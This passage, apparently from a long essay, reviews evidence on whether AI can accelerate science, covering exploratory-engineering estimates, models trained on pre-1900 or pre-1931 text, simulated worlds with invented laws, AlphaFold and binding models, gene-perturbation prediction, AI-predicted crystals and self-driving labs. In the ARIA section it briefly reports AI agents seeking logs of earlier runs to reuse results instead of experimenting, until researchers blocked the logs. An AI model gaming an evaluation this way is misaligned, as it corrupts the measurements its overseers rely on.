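2. State assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by arguing that it isn't necessary. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build nanotechnology in a few years, smarter ones could too. This seems right, but if the human-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might still succeed.

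The third step, estimating development time, is the harder problem because it requires estimating how often things will go wrong. Exploratory engineers normally leave that estimate out, and it is missing from both of the examples that Epoch AI discusses at most length. Epoch AI defends exploratory engineering partly by saying that it is easier to show a plausible pathway than to say when something will exist.

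In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked whether a civilisation could send self-copying probes to every galaxy it could reach. Their design starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet for material to build more solar collectors, which power more mining. On their assumptions, Mercury is used up after 31 years. The collectors then surround the Sun, and about six hours of its output is enough to launch all the probes at up to 99 per cent of the speed of light.

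The six-hour launch time is for fusion-powered probes that travel at 80 per cent of light speed and need to slow down at the other end. Each probe must weigh nearly 14 tonnes at launch to deliver a 30-gram self-copying machine, according to the relativistic version of Tsiolkovsky's equation. Nobody has designed that machine, and Armstrong and Sandberg chose its weight by comparison with living things such as acorns. The only detailed design they cite, from 1980, is for a 500-tonne machine, which would increase the launch time to 11,400 years.

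They also assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does and automate any task a person can perform. These assumptions take the place of all the development and testing. The 31 years begin when the machines already work, and Armstrong and Sandberg allow "the next few millennia" for inventing them. Allowing that long was reasonable for their purpose, because they wanted to know why no aliens have arrived, and a few thousand years hardly matter over the age of a galaxy. But Epoch AI describes the result as showing that humanity could launch the project within decades, which leaves out the time needed to invent the machines.

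In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that a solar power system could double in about 16 days if robots did all the work. Epoch AI says this is the only public example it knows of that combines exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. Binder replaces today's panels, which are built to last 25 years, with a thin plastic film that lasts one. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, building the system takes about 0.9 megajoules for each watt it delivers. A watt is 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the system produces as much energy as it took to build in a little over ten days, compared with about a year for today's panels. The 16-day estimate also accounts for the factories and the time it takes to build them.

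This design is much closer to existing technology than a 30-gram probe, and Binder deliberately leaves out nanotechnology. But he allows for "decades of engineering advances" before the doubling starts. The type of solar cell he chose is not yet in large-scale use. One catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, though he calculates that a simpler substitute would reduce their efficiency only from 55 to 50 per cent. Vasco Grilo, reposting the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), commented that Binder's analyses show that such growth is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

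Some of the missing tests could be short. In a system that doubles every 16 days, only about 2 per cent of the panels are more than three months old, so it would barely matter if they all failed at that age. Engineers could learn most of what they needed by testing panels outdoors for three months rather than a year. The system's robots and computer chips are a bigger uncertainty. Binder says they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing, and that their production speed is harder to work out from first principles.

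## Tests of whether AI systems can rediscover laws of nature

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI model only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it would come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Researchers can't rerun a historical discovery with different people, but they can give different AI models the same data. Tests like this therefore come closest to a controlled experiment on how much an intelligent system can discover from existing data.

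Einstein published his idea about gravity and acceleration in 1907, so the training data for a model with a 1911 cutoff would include this starting point, and the model would only have to find the mathematics to go with it. That is still hard, since Einstein needed four more years and pursued a mistaken approach along the way. A 1906 cutoff would better test whether a model can find the idea itself.

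Passing the test would show that an AI can form the right hypothesis, but not that experiments are unnecessary, because the examiners already know the answer. Suppose the model proposes 1,000 theories of gravity and one of them is general relativity. The examiners would recognise it, but physicists in 1915 could not have. Picking one theory out of 1,000 equally plausible ones takes about ten bits of evidence, which the examiners would supply from a century of measurements. A stricter test would accept only one theory from each model. Einstein would have failed that test in early 1915, when he was sure of an incorrect draft of general relativity.

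*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal version. A committee of experts would choose a past breakthrough and give the AI system all the knowledge available before it and nothing later. The developers would not know the choice beforehand, so they could not prepare the system for that discovery.

### Models that have read only old texts

Michael Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, was a harder test than Hassabis's. Hla trained a model with about 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. Hla then trained it on more physics text, gave it observations that 19th-century physics could not explain, and rewarded good answers about why that physics failed. Hla's page *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* lists three of these observations: the way light knocks electrons out of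 metal, the glow of hot objects, and radioactive decay.

That version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one did better. Hla said the model was too small to do meaningful physics but sometimes produced part of the right idea, for example that light comes in definite amounts of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent.

These fragments are weaker evidence than they look, partly because the prompts picked out the few observations that turned out to matter, whereas a physicist in 1899 had thousands of results to choose from. In addition, whoever or whatever assigns the rewards presumably uses knowledge of modern physics to judge which answers are promising. The rewards can therefore convey some 20th-century physics to the model even if the training text contains none.

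Talkie is a larger model, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They mention Hassabis's question, but Talkie can't be used to answer it, because its training data continues for 15 years after general relativity was published.

They tested Talkie instead on a later invention, the programming language Python. They showed it a few example programs, asked it to write new ones, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. Talkie solved only very simple problems. In one, it saw a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places forward, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Its makers say such models are slowly improving at this as they get bigger. Here too, someone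 other than Talkie checked the answers, by running all 100 programs to see whether any worked.

Cutting off the training data in 1911 also makes a model worse at reasoning, because language models get much of their reasoning ability from reading enormous amounts of text. Talkie does worse than an identical model trained on modern web pages, even on questions that would have made sense in 1930. Transcription errors are part of the reason. In the developers' experiments, a model trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. The developers think they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. If a model like that failed to find relativity, it would show little about what a much better reasoner could do with the same books.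 The collection would also have to include German books, since Einstein published mostly in German.

### Later knowledge in old books

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* points out that a book from 1925 may carry a preface from a 1960 edition. Library catalogues also sometimes give the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered their texts for anachronisms, but an earlier version of Talkie could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. The current version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, but when someone asked it whether a second world war was coming, it answered no. Questioning a model is therefore an unreliable way to find out what its training data contained.

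Even a very good filter might let through enough later text to undermine the test. If one token in a million slipped through, Talkie's training text would contain about 200,000 words from after 1930. For a model with a 1911 cutoff, that much later text could include a textbook on relativity.

Researchers have developed ways to measure such leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and treats a correct answer about anything after the cutoff as a sign of leakage. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, measures the probability the model assigns to chronicles of each year before and after 1840. The probability is lower for later years, as expected, but this is also true of models of old texts that have no cutoff in 1840, so the drop doesn't prove that the cutoff held. Both methods look for knowledge of events.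 A leaked idea, such as matter curving space, would be harder to catch because a sentence about it doesn't have to refer to anything with a date.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a strong modern model to ignore everything after 1911, though a much easier approach, does not reliably remove later knowledge. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms to test whether models can derive a solution or only remember it, but a model might still recognise the discovery behind the puzzle.

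In March 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing a model on a discovery too recent for it to have read about. This looks like the most useful design for the dispute over existing data, because it would give the best available model nearly all of today's scientific literature. But discoveries on the scale of relativity are rare, and researchers would have to run the test before new models are trained on the answer.

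### Worlds with invented laws

Another way to prevent leaks is to make up the laws. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe five simulated worlds they built at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules, which differ from those on Earth. Rowstron and Chadha keep the rules secret so that future models can't learn them in training.

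Their AI system, Albert, explores each world with three to six fictitious instruments. It begins with general observations. Then one part of the system proposes several hypotheses with an experiment for each, another picks one to test, and a third runs the experiment. Albert repeats this until it submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. Rowstron and Chadha used various Gemini and GPT models as Albert's reasoner, ran each three times in each world, and counted the rules found in the best run.

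| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | All 5 rules | 2 rules |
| Cause and effect | All but 1 | All |
| Ecology, genetics, physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

No model found every rule in the ecology, genetics or physics worlds. GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 rules, assuming every world has exactly five. Scores had risen sharply in the six months before the study came out in June 2026, and OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since.

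This is good evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat variations on their training data. Albert also had to choose its own experiments, which Hassabis's test does not require. But the scoring is generous. If a model had an even chance of finding each of five rules in any one run, it would average 2.5 rules per run and about 3.4 in the best of three runs. False rules don't lower the score either, so a theory with three true rules and two false ones scores the same as one with only the three true rules. In a real laboratory, researchers would need more experiments to find out which rules were true.

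In early runs, some of the AI agents looked for the logs of previous attempts and tried to use those results instead of running new experiments. This was a sensible strategy for the agents, but it spoiled the comparison, so Rowstron and Chadha blocked their access to the logs.

They also measured how many experiments the systems used on one task. Albert had to combine 40 ingredients into the best possible material, using noisy measurements and with a penalty for each experiment after the first 15. When they could write their own programs, Gemini 3.1 averaged about 159 experiments and GPT-5.4 about 35. Gemini's materials were better on average, so at least some of its extra experiments helped. When GPT-5.4 could also keep notes on which strategies had worked in earlier attempts, it averaged 22.5 experiments. The choice of planner can therefore change the number of experiments severalfold,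 though GPT-5.4 may have used fewer partly because it stopped at a worse material.

These tests don't measure how much calendar time real experiments would take, because an experiment in a simulated world doesn't have to wait for cells to grow. The designers of these worlds also made everything in them observable and supplied suitable instruments, whereas scientists often have to invent the instruments they need.

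### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Unlike Albert, which could intervene in its worlds, the model in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) learned only from observations. It was a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, with 109 million parameters, trained on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It learned to predict each planet's next position with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

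Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses with a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. To test whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force on each planet. They gave it the correct force for 1 per cent of the points in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

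The researchers then repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described the transformer's predicted forces. Each sample of solar systems produced a different formula, and the formulas were nonsense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the researchers replaced the transformer with a simple method that was given the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search on its predictions found Newton's law.

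The transformer failed to find how gravity changes with distance, although this law was identifiable, in the sense used earlier, from its data. A planet's path shows its acceleration, which always points towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. The path reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, because light and heavy planets move alike, but the researchers allowed for this by including two correct force values from each test system.

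Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newton's law had surely appeared many times in their training data. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, in a prompt that did not mention force. Most of their predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. In the example prompt, the planet ends up about 5 per cent closer to the sun than it started. An inverse-square force would grow by 11 per cent and an inverse-cube force by 17 per cent, so a physics student could probably have told the two laws apart. The test was small, however, and the models date from 2025.

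Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the transformer's failure to its setup. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the transformer started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to make the model less sensitive to small errors. Their transformer then learned Kepler's approach, and numbers inside it closely matched the length and width of each ellipse. When they limited its input to the two latest positions, numbers inside it matched the gravitational force instead, with an R² of about 0.999.

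This result supports the view that a better reasoner could find laws that others have missed in old data. But the researchers provided the decisive hint by limiting the transformer to two positions, which they knew were enough for Newton's law. Without that limit, nothing favoured learning a force law, since the version that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions. Those predictions would presumably fail if another star passed by and disturbed the orbits, whereas a force law would still apply.

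Liu and colleagues also had to know what they were looking for, because their transformer did not output a law and they found the force by searching its internal numbers. Vafa and colleagues had already argued that such a search can't show whether a network uses the information it contains on new problems. Liu and colleagues have only partly answered this objection, because they did not repeat the earlier test of training the model to predict forces from a few examples.

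### Whether language models can make the leap

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models can find patterns in data and derive consequences from assumptions, but can't invent the assumptions of a new theory. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that they are capable of a weaker kind of invention, in which a model picks the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms. But he thinks they can't invent a cause that no text has described. He thinks Einstein invented such a cause by imagining physical sensations, such as falling freely without feeling one's own weight, or standing in an accelerating lift. A model trained only on text has no sensations to imagine, so Zahavy recommends building AI systems around realistic simulations of the physical world.

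He adds that AI models learn by correcting their errors, so an AI would probably have kept Newton's theory and explained Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, as astronomers did.

Einstein may well have had the idea the way Zahavy describes, but a short argument from one measured fact also leads to it. If all objects fall at the same rate, then things around a falling person fall alongside and seem to float, as they would far from any planet. A reasoner doesn't need an error in the data to start looking, either. Zahavy himself thinks an AI could notice that Newton's physics conflicts with the theory of light. The ARIA study is further evidence against his view, because the models worked out rules for worlds that nobody has felt or seen. It is weaker evidence on the biggest leaps, since nobody outside ARIA knows how far those rules depart from familiar ideas.

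In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) see no fundamental limit on AI creativity, citing a strange winning move in the board game Go and recent results in mathematics. They agree with Zahavy that no AI has yet discovered a new principle of physics, but give a different reason. They argue that new ideas are easy to produce, and that the hard part is judging which ones are worth years of work. Good physicists seldom write down how they make that judgement, so models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards what most experts already believe.

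Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the writer Adam Mastroianni making a similar point. He says that a brilliant AI in ancient Greece, if asked how to land on the Moon, would reply that the Moon is a god. That might be true of a model that repeats the majority view. But a model that weighed everything it had read could have done better, because the philosopher Anaxagoras taught in the fifth century BC that the Moon was made of earth.

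AI systems no longer have much trouble deriving consequences from a given theory. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, researchers at Yale and elsewhere examined 250 supposedly wrong answers by AI models on physics tests and found only 12 real physics errors. Most of the rest came from faulty questions or marking. After the researchers removed the flawed problems from one test, a leading model solved 94 per cent of the remaining 54 within four attempts. John Sous of Yale, one of the researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but says it is not yet clear whether it can carry out research from start to finish.

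Shalyt and colleagues also think that if AI systems passed both the historical tests and the invented-world tests but made no comparable advance in real physics, this would suggest that the remaining laws are too complicated to find or too hard to test.

Quantum gravity, the search for a theory that combines quantum mechanics with general relativity, could be such a case. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes a November 2026 paper in which the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposes a new approach, developed with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The approach gives finite answers where such calculations usually give infinite ones, and it reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies. Other physicists' reactions were mixed. Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that he attributed to the AI, and Peter Woit called the paper a publicity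 stunt.

Even a flawless paper would not settle the question. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) says that physicists already have several candidate theories but no experiment that shows which is right. Many of the predicted effects become strong only at energies about a million billion times higher than the Large Hadron Collider can reach. A better reasoner might find a more practical test. Physicists have already proposed looking for quantum effects in the gravitational pull between two tiny objects in a laboratory, but nobody has managed it yet because the pull is extremely weak and almost any disturbance would hide the effect.

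## AI predictions checked in the laboratory

Researchers have done many laboratory experiments to check AI predictions about the shapes of proteins, the way cells respond when a gene changes, and the existence of new crystals. The AI models all learned from earlier measurements, but some had far more useful data than others.

### Protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. To find the shape, they often have to grow a crystal of the protein, scatter X-rays off it and calculate the positions of the atoms from the resulting pattern. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that this kind of work takes months to years for a single structure. Since 1971, laboratories have deposited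 their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

DeepMind trained its AI system AlphaFold on this archive. In 2020 it entered AlphaFold in CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories have recently measured but not yet published. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) reports a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is informally considered competitive with an experiment. The median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (0.096 nanometres), which is less than the width of a carbon atom and about a third of the next-best entrant's 2.8 ångströms.

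People on both sides of the dispute cite this result. Sceptics point mainly to AlphaFold's training on about 170,000 measured structures. Liang and Zardecki (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, say that the protein research honoured by the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry "depended critically" on open access to the PDB archive. Jumper and colleagues say the archive covers around 100,000 different proteins. If each structure took only three months to determine, that is 25,000 years of work.

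Optimists can point to how much measurement AlphaFold made unnecessary. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had yielded structures covering 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold makes predictions with very high confidence for 36 per cent, and many of the rest probably lie in stretches that have no fixed shape. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that the public database of AlphaFold's predictions covered more than 214 million protein sequences by 2023.

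AlphaFold's rivals could use the same archive, so its lead came mainly from a better method. Part of that method was to use the sequences of related proteins, which don't show shape directly. Related proteins in different species have different sequences but nearly the same fold. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one bigger may do harm unless the other gets smaller, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. AlphaFold looks for such patterns across related sequences, and it learned from the measured structures how to predict a protein's shape from them.

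DeepMind also got more out of its data by having AlphaFold predict the shapes of about 350,000 more sequences. Training a new version on the most confident predictions and the measured structures together made it considerably more accurate. This is good evidence that a better reasoner can find answers in existing records that others have missed. Calculating the fold from the forces between atoms, the approach closest to the simulations discussed earlier, had worked poorly even for medium-sized proteins.

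Later checks found more errors than the contest score might suggest. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues compared predictions with X-ray data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023). Even where AlphaFold was most confident, 10 per cent of the amino acids were more than 2 ångströms from their measured positions. Where it was at least moderately confident, about 7 per cent of side chains (the parts that differ from one amino acid to another) clearly contradicted the data. Some of this disagreement may be real flexibility, since 2 per cent of side chains fail the same test when two different crystals of the same protein are compared.

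AlphaFold has also made the experiments faster. An X-ray detector records how bright each scattered beam is but not its phase, the timing of the wave's peaks, so crystallographers often need a similar structure as a starting guess. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where an AlphaFold prediction worked as the guess after every structure in the archive had failed. Laboratories have kept measuring structures since AlphaFold's success, adding roughly 12,000 a year to the archive, which held more than 230,000 by October 2025.

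### Binding and motion

To design a drug, chemists need to know how a small molecule sits in a protein, and the protein may change shape to hold it. AlphaFold 3 and similar models predict the protein's shape and the molecule's position together. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5 per cent of molecules within 2 ångströms of the right position, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. But many test cases may have closely resembled structures in the training data.

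Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, collected 2,600 structures published after the models' training cutoff and sorted them by how closely they resembled anything published before it. All four models they tested became less accurate as the resemblance fell. The models usually found the right pocket in the protein but placed an unfamiliar molecule wrongly inside it. They did better with molecules that appear in many measured structures, such as the helper molecules that enzymes use. A newer model, Boltz-2, was trained on over 25,000 more archive entries. The extra entries meant that more of the test cases had a close relative in its training data, but they did not seem to help with the cases that had none.

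Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. They had measured how hundreds of drug-like molecules bind to one protein of the virus that causes Covid-19 and kept the structures unpublished. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70 per cent of 489 molecules correctly, and Boltz-2 placed 53 per cent. An older program that scores positions with approximate physics placed 40 per cent, although it started from a measured structure of the protein. AlphaFold 3 did about as well on molecules chemically unlike any in its training data as on familiar ones.

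The two results conflict less than they seem to. The molecules in the second test were often new, but they were tested on a protein the models could have seen in training. Kim and colleagues say that public databases held structures of up to 326 of their earlier molecules bound to this protein before the models' training cutoffs. Škrinjar and colleagues measured resemblance by the pocket and the molecule's position in it, and many of the 489 cases might count as familiar by that standard.

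Changes in the protein's shape were much harder to predict. In 20 of the crystals, a loop of the protein had swung open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these changes. It predicted 4 of 19 cases of a smaller twist, as well as eight twists that had not happened. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the packing of molecules in the crystal may have caused some of the real changes. Other proteins switch between two very different folds. AlphaFold has had some success with these, but *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) cites work that attributes this success to memorised structures.

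Chemists therefore still need crystallography to see exactly how an unfamiliar molecule binds. Electron microscopy often works better for a protein that moves, because it images many frozen copies, which a computer can sort by shape. The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

### How cells respond to gene changes

Biologists can switch a gene off, or turn it up, and measure the activity of thousands of other genes in the same cells. A model that reliably predicted the results would save many experiments. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models, five of them already trained on large collections of cell data, in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

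Their first test used leukaemia cells in which other researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 genes pairs. Each model could learn from all the single-gene results and half of the pairs, and had to predict the results for the other 62 pairs. The score was the distance between predicted and measured activity across the 1,000 most active genes.

The comparison method simply adds the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and turning up gene B triples it, the method predicts that turning up both will raise it sixfold. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this method.

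Adding the effects of individual changes can't predict interactions, in which two changes together have an effect that you wouldn't expect from either alone. About 4 per cent of the measured effects (5,035 of 124,000) were interactions. Predicting them is the main reason to want a more sophisticated model, but the deep-learning models were no better at finding them than a method that always predicts no change.

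In a second test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that had not been changed in the training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a method that always predicts the average of the training results. Another linear model, trained on gene changes in a different cell line, performed best. Training on huge collections of undisturbed cells helped only a little. This is roughly what we would expect, since observing cells doesn't generally reveal what would happen if we changed them.

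Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, but Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at the drug company Pfizer, reached a similar conclusion in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*. *Systema* also found that simple averages did about as well as established models on ten datasets.

Defenders of the deep-learning models mostly object to how these studies measure accuracy. Many gene changes cause some of the same responses in a cell, so the average response is a fairly accurate guess for almost any gene, even though it can't distinguish the effects of one gene from those of another. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, says that deep-learning models do better on some newer measures and that the question is still unsettled.

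The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published a model called STATE in the journal *Cell* in 2026. STATE learned from nearly 170 million undisturbed cells and more than 100 million that researchers had treated with drugs or immune signals or genetically altered. Myllia Biotechnology's *A Landmark STATE Model Publication in Cell* reports that STATE was 50 per cent better than existing methods at distinguishing the effects of different treatments, and twice as accurate at identifying the genes that respond. Myllia sells this kind of data, and its figures don't show how far STATE beats a simple average.

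Simple methods are still competitive on some tasks. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported success on four datasets. The task was to predict how one group of cells responds to a treatment that researchers have already tried on other groups.

The people who build these models are now paying for more measurements. In January 2026, Tahoe Therapeutics, Arc Institute and Biohub announced a plan to measure 120 million more cells, covering 225,000 combinations of drug and patient (*Tahoe Therapeutics, Arc Institute, and Biohub Partner*). Tahoe's chief science officer said that data is the bottleneck. Tahoe has a reason to say this because it produces such data, but the other two partners are also funding the project.

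### New leads from a finished experiment

AI systems can also look for explanations of existing laboratory results. In March 2026 the company PerturbAI released an atlas of the mouse brain. *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (2026) reports that the researchers disrupted 1,947 disease-related genes and measured gene activity in more than 7.7 million brain cells. The cells came from 74 mice, according to Orelli (2026) in *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data*.

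That October, OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research published an analysis of the atlas that thousands of AI agents had carried out. Each agent took one disrupted gene, studied how the cells had responded, and searched the scientific literature for an explanation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* reports that the agents finished in 32 minutes, and that the researchers estimate people would need months to a year for the same work. As worded in OpenAI's announcement, which the blog Noahpinion quotes, that estimate assumes people would study the genes one at a time. Fifty people splitting a year's work could finish in about a week.

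One lead concerns DCTN1, a gene linked to a rare brain disease with symptoms like those of Parkinson's. Disrupting it made the genes for making cholesterol more active. The agents connected this with earlier findings that cells make extra cholesterol when they can't move it around properly, and suggested that misplaced cholesterol might contribute to the disease. Another lead is that disrupting Tsc2 changed certain neurons much more than disrupting Tsc1 did, although the two genes work together.

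In a blind comparison of 20 pairs of reports, biologists preferred the report from many AI agents in 75 per cent of their judgements and the one from a single agent in 16.7 per cent, with the rest ties, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026). This shows that the biologists found the reports convincing, but it doesn't establish that the reports were correct.

The leads came from reading, as Swanson's idea about fish oil did, but they depended on an experiment with 74 mice and on many earlier experiments. They also need further experiments to test them. For the DCTN1 idea, biologists would have to disrupt the gene in neurons, see where the cholesterol goes, and find out whether correcting the problem keeps the cells alive. The agents saved time on interpretation, and may save more if they help biologists choose which of the 1,947 genes to study first.

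### Crystals that exist only in a computer

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, including 381,000 that it considered the most stable. A crystal counted as stable if its calculated energy was lower than that of any mixture of known compounds made from the same elements. DeepMind checked the predictions with another calculation, using density functional theory, the approximate method described earlier. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the crystals.

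On the same day, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic laboratory had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it tried to make over 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

In 2024 a group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. They thought the software had misidentified most of the products and that the rest were already known. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different metals share positions at random, whereas the predictions had put each metal in its own position.

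The original calculations were prone to this mistake because they described crystals at absolute zero, and heat favours disorder. If two metals in equal amounts share a set of positions at random, the free energy falls by RT ln 2 per mole of positions, where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. At 1,000°C this is about 1.8 kcal per mole, which can easily outweigh a small energy advantage for the ordered crystal. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an automated laboratory could do.

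In 2024, the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a selection of the crystals GNoME had predicted and found little evidence that any were new, believable and useful at once. Many contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, so hardly anyone would want to make them.

In more recent projects, researchers have made a few of the predicted materials. In January 2025 Microsoft researchers described MatterGen, which designs crystals with requested properties. They asked it for a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and a laboratory made one of its suggestions, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. The measured stiffness was 169 gigapascals, about 15 per cent below the target. But the two metals were again mixed at random in the crystal, and the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out that the compound had been known since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training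 data. The test showed that MatterGen could pick out a material with roughly the right stiffness, but it didn't show that MatterGen could discover a new material.

Later in 2025, a team led from MIT used a tool called SCIGEN to generate more than ten million candidates with atoms in unusual geometric patterns. About a million passed a stability check, and the team ran detailed simulations on 26,000 of them. Collaborators made two new compounds, TiPdBi and TiPbSb, whose properties largely agreed with the predictions. This is a success, but two hand-picked compounds can't show what share of the million could exist.

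### Whether earlier data explain the results

| What the AI predicts | Measurements it could learn from | What happened when people checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protein shapes | About 170,000 structures, and far more related sequences | Usually right, with errors in detail |
| How small molecules bind | Part of the same archive, with little on most drug-like molecules | Often right for familiar pockets, worse for unfamiliar ones |
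| Effects of gene changes | Up to 100 million treated cells, but few combinations of genes | Often no better than adding or averaging |
| New inorganic crystals | More than 200,000 known crystals, but few records of failed attempts | A few confirmed, and many already known or misidentified |

The number of measurements doesn't explain this pattern. STATE's training data included hundreds of times as many treated cells as AlphaFold's included protein structures, and the main database of inorganic crystals is about as large as the protein archive.

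The accuracy of a model's predictions depends more on how well its data cover the question than on how much data there is. Millions of cells that received the same treatment are mostly repeats of one experiment. The leukaemia dataset records the activity of 19,264 genes, which could form about 186 million pairs. The researchers had tested 124 of those pairs. In materials science, the databases list compounds that chemists managed to make, but chemists rarely publish failed attempts, so a model has few examples of plausible crystals that don't form.

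Even so, proteins may be an easier problem. Evolution has mostly kept sequences that fold reliably and has left records of which changes a protein tolerates. Nothing similar exists for an arbitrary mixture of metals. Comparisons within a field are more convincing because the problem stays the same. The binding models did best on pockets and molecules like those laboratories had already measured, and the model that best predicted gene changes was trained on gene changes in other cells.

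The protein contest is the main evidence that a better method can also make a large difference. Researchers had been adding structures to the archive for decades, and AlphaFold had about a third of its nearest rival's error without a new kind of measurement. Somebody may do the same with the existing data on cells, but that is hard to know in advance. In 2017, few people would have guessed that the protein archive already held enough data.

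## AI systems that run experiments, and the road to an approved drug

AlphaFold could learn from an archive that laboratories had spent decades filling. Most questions in biology have no such archive, so researchers have to make new measurements, and they increasingly let AI systems choose which ones. In a closed-loop laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines run it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one.

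*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes about the simplest possible version, in which a robot mixes dyes to match a target colour. Each round has five steps:

1. Propose. The software suggests how much of each dye to mix.
2. Translate. A program turns the suggestion into a protocol, a list of exact instructions for the robot.
3. Run. The robot dispenses the dyes.
4. Read out. An instrument measures how much light the mixture absorbs at each wavelength.
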